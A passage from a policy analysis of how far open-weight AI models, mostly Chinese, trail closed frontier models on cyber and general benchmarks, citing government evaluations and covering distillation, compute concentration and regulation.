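GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The researchers also ran a larger set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open model again matched the same closed models. This is reassuring because UK AISI has found elsewhere that raising the token limit changes how capable the models seem and how fast the frontier seems to move.

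UK AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One of these tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models even when it was new. UK AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by more than that on long tasks.

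In UK AISI's internal tests, open models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. The lag in cybersecurity appears to have shrunk by two or three months since then, though outsiders can't check how closely the older tests resemble the newer ones. The simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones because nobody is defending them.

The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker or defender could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which makes up for some of the difference in ability.

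The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched all came out by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever observed. The institute warned that the lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more subjects. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical model is like the ECI's, except that the chance of success rises equally sharply with ability on every question. CAISI gives the five subjects equal weight and reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored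 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months older.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity alone it was level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, which agrees with UK AISI's result on narrow tasks. The scores on individual tests vary much more:

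| Benchmark | Public or private | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | Public | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The two models score almost the same in science and mathematics, where both are close to full marks and a better model could score only slightly higher. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as the other model.

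*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 achieved the benchmark's most serious outcome on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole sequence in one of ten runs, and only four publicly released closed models had completed it before.

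### Did open models repeat the April jump?

The evidence that downloadable models have narrowed the gap with the best closed ones comes mainly from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai's results, as summarised by news.baeke.info (2026), show it scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. That is above the 40.7% CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 and close to Mythos Preview's 57.2%.

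Z.ai tested its own model, and its scoring rule combines what the model achieved on each task across three revisions, which could raise the result (Z.ai, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). But Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 is close to the 21% and 24% that the government testers got, so its method doesn't seem to have inflated the figures by much. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

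Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with cyber capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in stressing the dangers of a free rival. But the conclusion also means that Anthropic's own lead had lasted only a few months, which isn't especially flattering to the company.

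*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports a longer lag. It uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the index that combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. That means January or February, before Mythos Preview, if the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August. If it is counted from October, the date is March or April, and the two findings roughly agree.

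Even on the longer estimate, an open model came much closer to the April models than GLM-5.2 had in June. Meanwhile, the best closed models also improved. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%.

### Why the estimates differ

Several groups have tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so their results show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
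|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | About 2 months | Under 2 months (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis's index, as used by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | Over 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

The developers' figures are the lowest, partly because developers choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any scores. A developer can also train a model to do well on public benchmarks, or accidentally include the questions in its training data. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a mostly private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, they scored 46% and 79%.

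Epoch AI's researchers have also noticed that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. That would make the ECI understate the lag, since most of its results come from public benchmarks.

How far downloadable models trail may depend as much on the length of the tasks as on whether the test is private. PortBench is private, but its tasks are also long, because the model has to rewrite a whole program. UK AISI's narrow tasks are short, and GLM-5.2 trailed by only four months on them, even though developers presumably couldn't practise on them either.

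Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 98% of the time completes all of them in 52% of runs, while one that is right 95% of the time does so in only 19%. This arithmetic explains a large gap in scores on The Last Ones, but not a longer lag in months, because an older closed model with the same per-step reliability would fail just as often. A longer lag suggests that the open model is weaker at something only long tasks require.

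Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the missing ability is generalisation. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but sometimes lack a quality that people in the industry call "big model smell". UK AISI's researchers are more cautious, because they couldn't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of a security skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. They also tested models on fewer networks than narrow tasks.

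The gap also depends on the subject being tested. Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on general tests but far behind them in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, as a possible reason. A model can't learn much this way about subjects the stronger model refuses to help with.

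The gap also varies between cybersecurity tests. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On ExploitBench, however, Mythos 5 led by more than 20 points.

These estimates all leave out closed models that companies have built but not released. Epoch AI can't give an ECI to a model without enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Downloadable models therefore trail the best unreleased models by longer than the published figures. For defenders, though, it is usually more useful to measure the lag from the day they can use the closed model or at least learn what it can do.

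The measured lag also depends on whether an open model is dated from its announcement or from the release of its weights. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, eleven days after announcing the model, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later released them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During such a delay the developer can still control access. Two weeks makes little difference to a lag of six months, but it is a large part of the month or so by which Kimi K3 may have trailed on the Intelligence Index.

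An attacker may care more about whether a model refuses requests than about how capable it is. CAISI tested closed models with many of their safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public versions refuse some of the same requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards. An open model four months behind the closed ones could therefore be the best one available to someone whose requests the closed models would refuse.

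### How long until a model runs on a home computer?

Anyone can download the best open models, but few people own a computer that can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each one takes only four bits, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as nearly sixty gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Most users would have to rent hardware or use a company's service, and those suppliers are easier to regulate than private machines.

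Smaller models take longer to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding by its researchers that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that "everyone will have it". However, it applies to the frontier of a year earlier, and small models probably benefit even more than large ones from training aimed at public benchmarks.

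Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, has an ECI of 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April 2025, ten months earlier. Flash is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. At four bits each, those parameters need less than 18 gigabytes, so the model fits on one good gaming card. If the downloadable version is as good as the hosted one, the lag for home computers was still a little under a year.

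A capability in a new closed model may reach anyone who can pay for a server within about half a year, and people with a gaming computer some months later. The shorter delay matters more for threats from criminal groups and foreign governments, which can easily rent or buy a server. The longer one matters more for crimes that depend on thousands of amateurs, because these become much easier once the model runs at home.

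### A steady lag when the frontier speeds up

If the frontier moves faster while the lag stays the same, open models fall further behind in ability. Suppose open models are five months behind, and researchers measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. If that length doubles every ten months, the best closed models can do tasks 1.4 times as long as the best open ones. If it doubles every five months, the ratio is 2, and if it doubles every two and a half months, the ratio is 4. In general, the ratio is 2^(*L*/*T*), where *L* is the lag and *T* is the doubling time.

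UK AISI has found that the length of narrow cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better in its tests than the earlier trend predicted, but it wrote that it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

When progress speeds up but the lag stays the same, the few developers at the frontier matter more to a regulator, because more of the newest capabilities exist only in their models. Defenders also have a harder job, because they must prepare for a bigger change in the same five months. An organisation that needs a year to replace old software will still need a year, however fast AI improves.

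The lag can change. In the model of training costs described earlier, better algorithms shorten it as long as everyone has access to them. UK AISI's cybersecurity figures fit this, as the lag fell while progress was speeding up. But the lag will grow if the leaders keep their improvements secret, or if progress depends on computing power that followers can't afford.

Progress also comes in jumps, which an average lag doesn't show. If Mythos Preview made a new kind of attack practical in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 was the first open model to match it, there were four to five months to prepare before Z.ai published the weights at the end of August. Open models may take more or less time to match the next jump, and the average lag on general benchmarks is only a rough guide to how long.

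## Who makes near-frontier models and how followers keep up

More than three years after the objection took its present form, American and Chinese companies still make nearly all the models that come close to the frontier in tested capability. The users of these models are much more widely spread than the developers, because Chinese companies publish most of their best models for anyone to download.

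Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023, as measured by the ECI, was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four months to 14. (Google DeepMind counts as American here, though it is based in London and Epoch's data list it under both countries.)

The data behind this finding end in December 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 that September, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. An open-weight Alibaba model had already come within a tenth of a point of that score in July, which makes the lag just over three months, shorter than the minimum of Epoch's range. But each score is uncertain by about three points, or two to three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so the ends of the range are only approximate.

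Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models over nearly the same period was 3.5 months, half as long as for Chinese models. One reason is that Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model that isn't Chinese, briefly matched the best closed model in 2024.

### The gap during 2026

By the summer of 2026, several analysts thought the AI gap between the US and China had almost closed. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put it at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional belief that China lagged by six to eight months (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces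 AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*).

Then, in late October, Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index to include more real software engineering, scientific research tasks and private tests. By early December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held nearly all the top places. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) notes that the same Kimi model had been fourth on the previous version of the index.

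The percentage gap on this index grew from 5% when K3 came out in July to 28% in December. Much of that increase must come from the new tests, since changing the tests alone moved K3.1 Pro down eight places. A percentage gap also looks small when the questions are easy for both models. Qi thinks the revision was reasonable because the new tests are closer to the long, difficult jobs people now want models to do. Government testers had also found that Chinese models trailed by more on long tasks.

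American models therefore still seem to lead in general capability, though not in every speciality. K3 led a ranking for web page design in July, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes ByteDance's Seedance as one of the most capable video generators.

The seven-month average is harder to update. Florian Brand, who had been using K3 for his own programming at the AI company Prime Intellect, discussed it with Nathan Lambert in July (*Open models recap*). He put it level with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which were three or four months older. Dario Amodei had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). Seven months is therefore probably too long for everyday coding and may be too short for the capabilities that regulators worry about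 most.

### How the best open models came to be Chinese

In 2023 many Chinese developers built their first language models on Meta's Llama, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). That dependence lasted about two years. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

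In December 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers. This count overstates the Chinese lead, because many of the 22 were versions of the same few models and only three beat gpt-oss-120b on the version of Artificial Analysis's index in the same table. The lead was clear by the following April, when Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that the three best open models came from Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi.

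Other Chinese developers have equally varied origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, while Meituan, which makes the LongCat models, is a food-delivery company. Gul writes that dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, whereas in the United States only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google really compete for the frontier.

Lambert and Brand applied a stricter standard to open models in July. They put only Moonshot and Z.ai in the top group, with DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind, and Brand expected MiniMax to join them by the end of the year. Gul's list is longer because it includes companies that excel at one thing, such as video. It still matters to a regulator because if one of the top five stopped publishing or went bankrupt, several experienced companies would be ready to take its place.

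But all of these companies answer to one government. To regulate them, other countries would mainly need an agreement with Beijing, which may be very hard to get but is a different task from policing developers worldwide. This fits much better with the claim that foreign states will have the technology than with the claim that everyone will.

American companies have been trying to regain the lead in open models. Google publishes its small Gemma models and Nvidia its Nemotron family. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, the trillion-parameter Inkling, in July 2026. Lambert described its scores as decent but not at the frontier. Lambert and Brand thought an American company might enter their top group by November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

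Europe has one developer at a comparable level, the French company Mistral. Mistral Large 3 was the only one of the top 25 open models on Chatbot Arena that was neither Chinese nor American. It did better with voters than on tests, scoring 40 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, compared with 59 for gpt-oss-120b.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It published the weights, a technical report and three of the systems it had used for training (Lv, 2026, in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it by far the largest open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

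K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Parts of its network are divided into small sub-networks called experts, and a routing step chooses a few of them for each piece of text. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so it needs far less computation per answer than its total size suggests, though a computer still has to hold all the weights in memory.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Because Moonshot chose the benchmarks, K3's poor record against Fable 5 is fairly good evidence that K3 was behind. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, judged K3 the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*).

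K3 was also less of a bargain than earlier Chinese models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost an average of $0.94 per task on its index, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Businesses had been choosing Chinese models largely for their low prices, and K3's price suggests that this advantage shrinks as the models approach the frontier.

Benchmark totals don't capture Brand's mixed experience with K3. The model wrote simpler and more readable code than OpenAI's models, but when Brand checked the code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex found unusual cases that K3 had missed.

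### A few makers, many users

Far more people use and modify open models than make them. Between August 2024 and August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and models from American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese originals, though the people who modified them could be anywhere. Models based on Alibaba's outnumbered those based on Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined.

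Axios reported in July 2026 that Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai had the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model only in 2025, and within 12 months it accounted for nearly a fifth of the text OpenRouter handled, according to Gul.

All these figures are imperfect. Most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter, so its data overstates the Chinese share. Download counts don't show how many people run a model afterwards or what they do with it. Nobody has a full count of users, which itself supports the objection, because a regulator has to find users before it can supervise them.

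The largest models are an exception, because most people have to use them through a hosting company. Brand thought that just loading K3's weights would take a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven hosting companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights.

Moonshot's licence also gives it some control over these hosts. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Willison. K2's licence, a year earlier, only required large businesses to display the model's name. But a licence restrains only companies that can be sued, so a criminal group with its own server can ignore it.

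### Three ways to keep up with less computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined three ways companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for the shortage: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could take them past the leaders. To narrow the gap, any of the three has to save the followers more compute than it saves the leaders.

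Followers also invent techniques. DeepSeek developed a way to compress the working memory a model needs as it processes and generates text. It also devised GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so developers don't need to train a second model to estimate how good each one is. Scarcity may even encourage such ideas, because a company with little to spare has more reason to risk an unusual design.

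But DeepSeek published both methods, so the leaders can use them too. The leaders also have more compute, which lets them test many more ideas, and they can pay researchers more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders developed most of the major innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. Ho thinks invention probably favours the leaders, if it favours anyone.

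Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much followers can gain from invention. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot reported that K3's methods used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. That improvement would have reduced a tenfold compute disadvantage to the equivalent of a fourfold one if the leaders had made no progress that year, but they were improving their methods too.

Copying is faster than inventing because a follower learns from a leader's success that something is possible, and often roughly how to do it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, other companies produced their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

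A follower still has to find out which details matter and then train a model, and the training alone might take three months. That is most of the shortest Chinese lag Epoch found, which was four months, so copying can hardly reduce the lag much below that. The leaders also copy from followers, especially those that publish their work.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from unless it has one in-house. DeepSeek showed what distillation can do by training several small Qwen models on R1's answers. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

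| Model | Parameters used at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copy did well, especially since it has only 32 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion in total. The smallest copy kept most of R1's ability on MATH but almost none on GPQA, where it scored 33.8%. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so random guessing gets 25%. A developer who showed only the MATH results could make the smallest copy look nearly as good as R1.

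Ho looked for evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers combined distillation with other techniques, so distillation explains at most part of the saving in training text. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho guesses from such examples that distillation lets followers use several times less compute.

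Ho concludes that the three routes together narrow the gap but don't close it, while acknowledging that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough could change the answer. Kimi K2.5's performance is consistent with this conclusion. It nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute, but by then GPT-5 was no longer the best model, and OpenAI had far more compute for the experiments that led to GPT-5's successors.

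### How much do followers depend on distillation?

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to Ho, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Other American developers made similar complaints, and in July US officials said that Moonshot had used distillation to make K3. Researchers replied that there was no evidence of this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

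Lambert accepts that Chinese companies distil American models but thinks this helps them less and less. Developers used to improve a pretrained language model mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good examples. A million examples from Claude would have been extremely valuable for that. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Examples from a stronger model still help start this process, and Lambert thinks they can save a follower a few months in a particular subject.

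Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had argued that reinforcement learning might instead make distillation more useful, because a follower could use the strongest American models to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert objected that grading the tens of millions of attempts in a large training run this way would be far too expensive and slow, and that a grader built for the purpose might work just as well. The expense may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. If each attempt is 50,000 tokens long, grading 30 million attempts at $5 per million tokens costs $7.5 million, which a well-funded company could pay. His objections about speed and purpose-built graders seem stronger.

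The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, either. Lambert reports that researchers have repeatedly tried to improve a leading open set of reasoning examples by replacing its teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with much stronger ones. They have mostly failed, and nobody knows why. The podcast also argues that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs, but few companies can build anything like it.

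Lambert gives more weight to how efficiently Chinese companies turn money into good models. Their researchers may cost less or have better training for this kind of work, and catching up costs less than exploring. Brand described teams of 200 to 300 people, mostly in their twenties, who concentrate on a single model. The companies also have few paying customers, which leaves more of their computing power for research. Chan (2026) similarly argues in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that distillation alone can't explain how close K3 came to the best American models.

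A partial test came in November 2026, when Z.ai missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 after OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their defences against distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who blamed the delay partly on these defences. Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source thought new American restrictions on computing power could delay it into 2027.

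This is the best evidence so far that followers depend on the leaders' models, but it comes from one person and concerns one model. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 the same week, using an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Google's Gemini 4 Neon matches GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the revised Artificial Analysis index, so Moonshot may have lost very little by switching. All the leading companies would have to adopt defences like these to slow followers much. Even then, Chan notes, large-scale distillation is hard to tell apart from legitimate use.

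The formula for a follower's lag gives a rough estimate of how much blocking distillation would slow followers. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by eight months. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a third, the lag falls to about four months, so blocking distillation would double the lag. If distillation saves a quarter of the compute, which is closer to Lambert's view, blocking it would add only about a month.

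In the first case, how fast a capability spreads depends heavily on what the leaders release and to whom. A company that kept a dangerous model to itself or to a few trusted customers would also keep followers from learning from it. In the second case, withholding the model would still keep it from the public but would hardly slow anyone building another. The evidence seems to favour something in between, with followers depending more on leaders in subjects where they have little data of their own.

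The leaders can also learn from models they haven't released. Ho expects AI to speed up AI research, which would help the companies with the best models most, even if their advantage in compute stayed the same. Qi suspects this may already be part of why American companies have pulled ahead again.

### Who decides to publish

A near-frontier model spreads only if its developer publishes the weights or loses control of them. Some companies have started publishing weights after withholding them, and others have stopped.

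Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. The company later reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model. By April 2026 it was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, though shortly afterwards it was reported to be planning open versions "eventually". Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company openly released its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

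Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. In April 2026 Ho saw signs that the company was moving further towards closed releases, but in July it announced that its next large model would be open-weight. Alibaba has a commercial reason to publish, since developers who build on its free models may later rent its cloud computers. Nvidia has a similar reason, since wider use of open models increases demand for its chips.

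Companies can also publish the weights under a restrictive licence. MiniMax's licences have become stricter. Tencent used to exclude users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea, but has moved to a standard open licence. Licence terms matter a great deal to businesses, but they do very little to stop someone who intends to commit a crime with the model.

Governments influence the choice too. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping committed China to openness and open source as a strategy, though Lambert noted that the speech contained few details. Meinhardt and colleagues think government support has contributed substantially to the success of China's open models but isn't the only cause, and they see no guarantee that the support will last.

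The best Chinese open model of 2025 had an ECI of 145, and the American gpt-oss-120b had 140, a difference of about five months at the frontier's recent pace. If Chinese companies had kept their models closed, people who use open models would have had to rely on American ones and would have been about five months further behind. That is a significant delay, but with less competition from free Chinese models, American companies would probably have had more reason to publish better open models.

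A Chinese decision to stop publishing models would affect only future ones. Thousands of people may already have copies of the current models, and Moonshot's technical report on K3 would still help other developers build their own.

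## Who controls the computing power, and what that lets a regulator reach

At the end of 2025, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration is some of the best evidence against the claim that there will soon be too many actors able to build powerful models for any authority to police. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and few companies make or own that many, although nobody can stop people from copying the weights of a model once they have the file.

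### Owners and users

Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). Google held about 5 million of them, mostly in chips of its own design, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the total (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

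These figures come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and they leave out smuggled chips and any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, not the customer's. A significant minority of the world's chips belong to owners outside the big categories, including dozens of smaller cloud companies. Projects backed by governments outside the US made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of those chips (Epoch AI).

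A second dataset uses customs records to estimate where chips end up, whoever owns them. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72% of AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips to the ownership figure for China raises it to 8% or 9%, close to the 10% estimated here. China's share is larger when measured by electricity use, at around 11% in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, because its chips do less work per watt. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound.

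In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power the five American developers with the most were using in December 2025. The estimates cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
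| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

China's whole stock, including smuggled chips, was a little under 2 million, about what OpenAI alone was using. But the five developers together used less than a third of the world's total. Companies use much of the rest to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve other cloud customers. Some of it could train large models if its owners chose to.

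OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, so a regulator could compare what they report with the records of the companies they rent from. This is harder with Google, which trains models on its own chips.

The spending gap between leaders and followers is about as wide as the gap in chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. That comparison relies partly on press reports of Anthropic's own projections (Epoch AI), but the projections would have to be wildly wrong to change the conclusion. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they also have less income to spend.

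### How many firms control each step

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed the large majority of the AI chips now in use (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*). All of them except Huawei are American.

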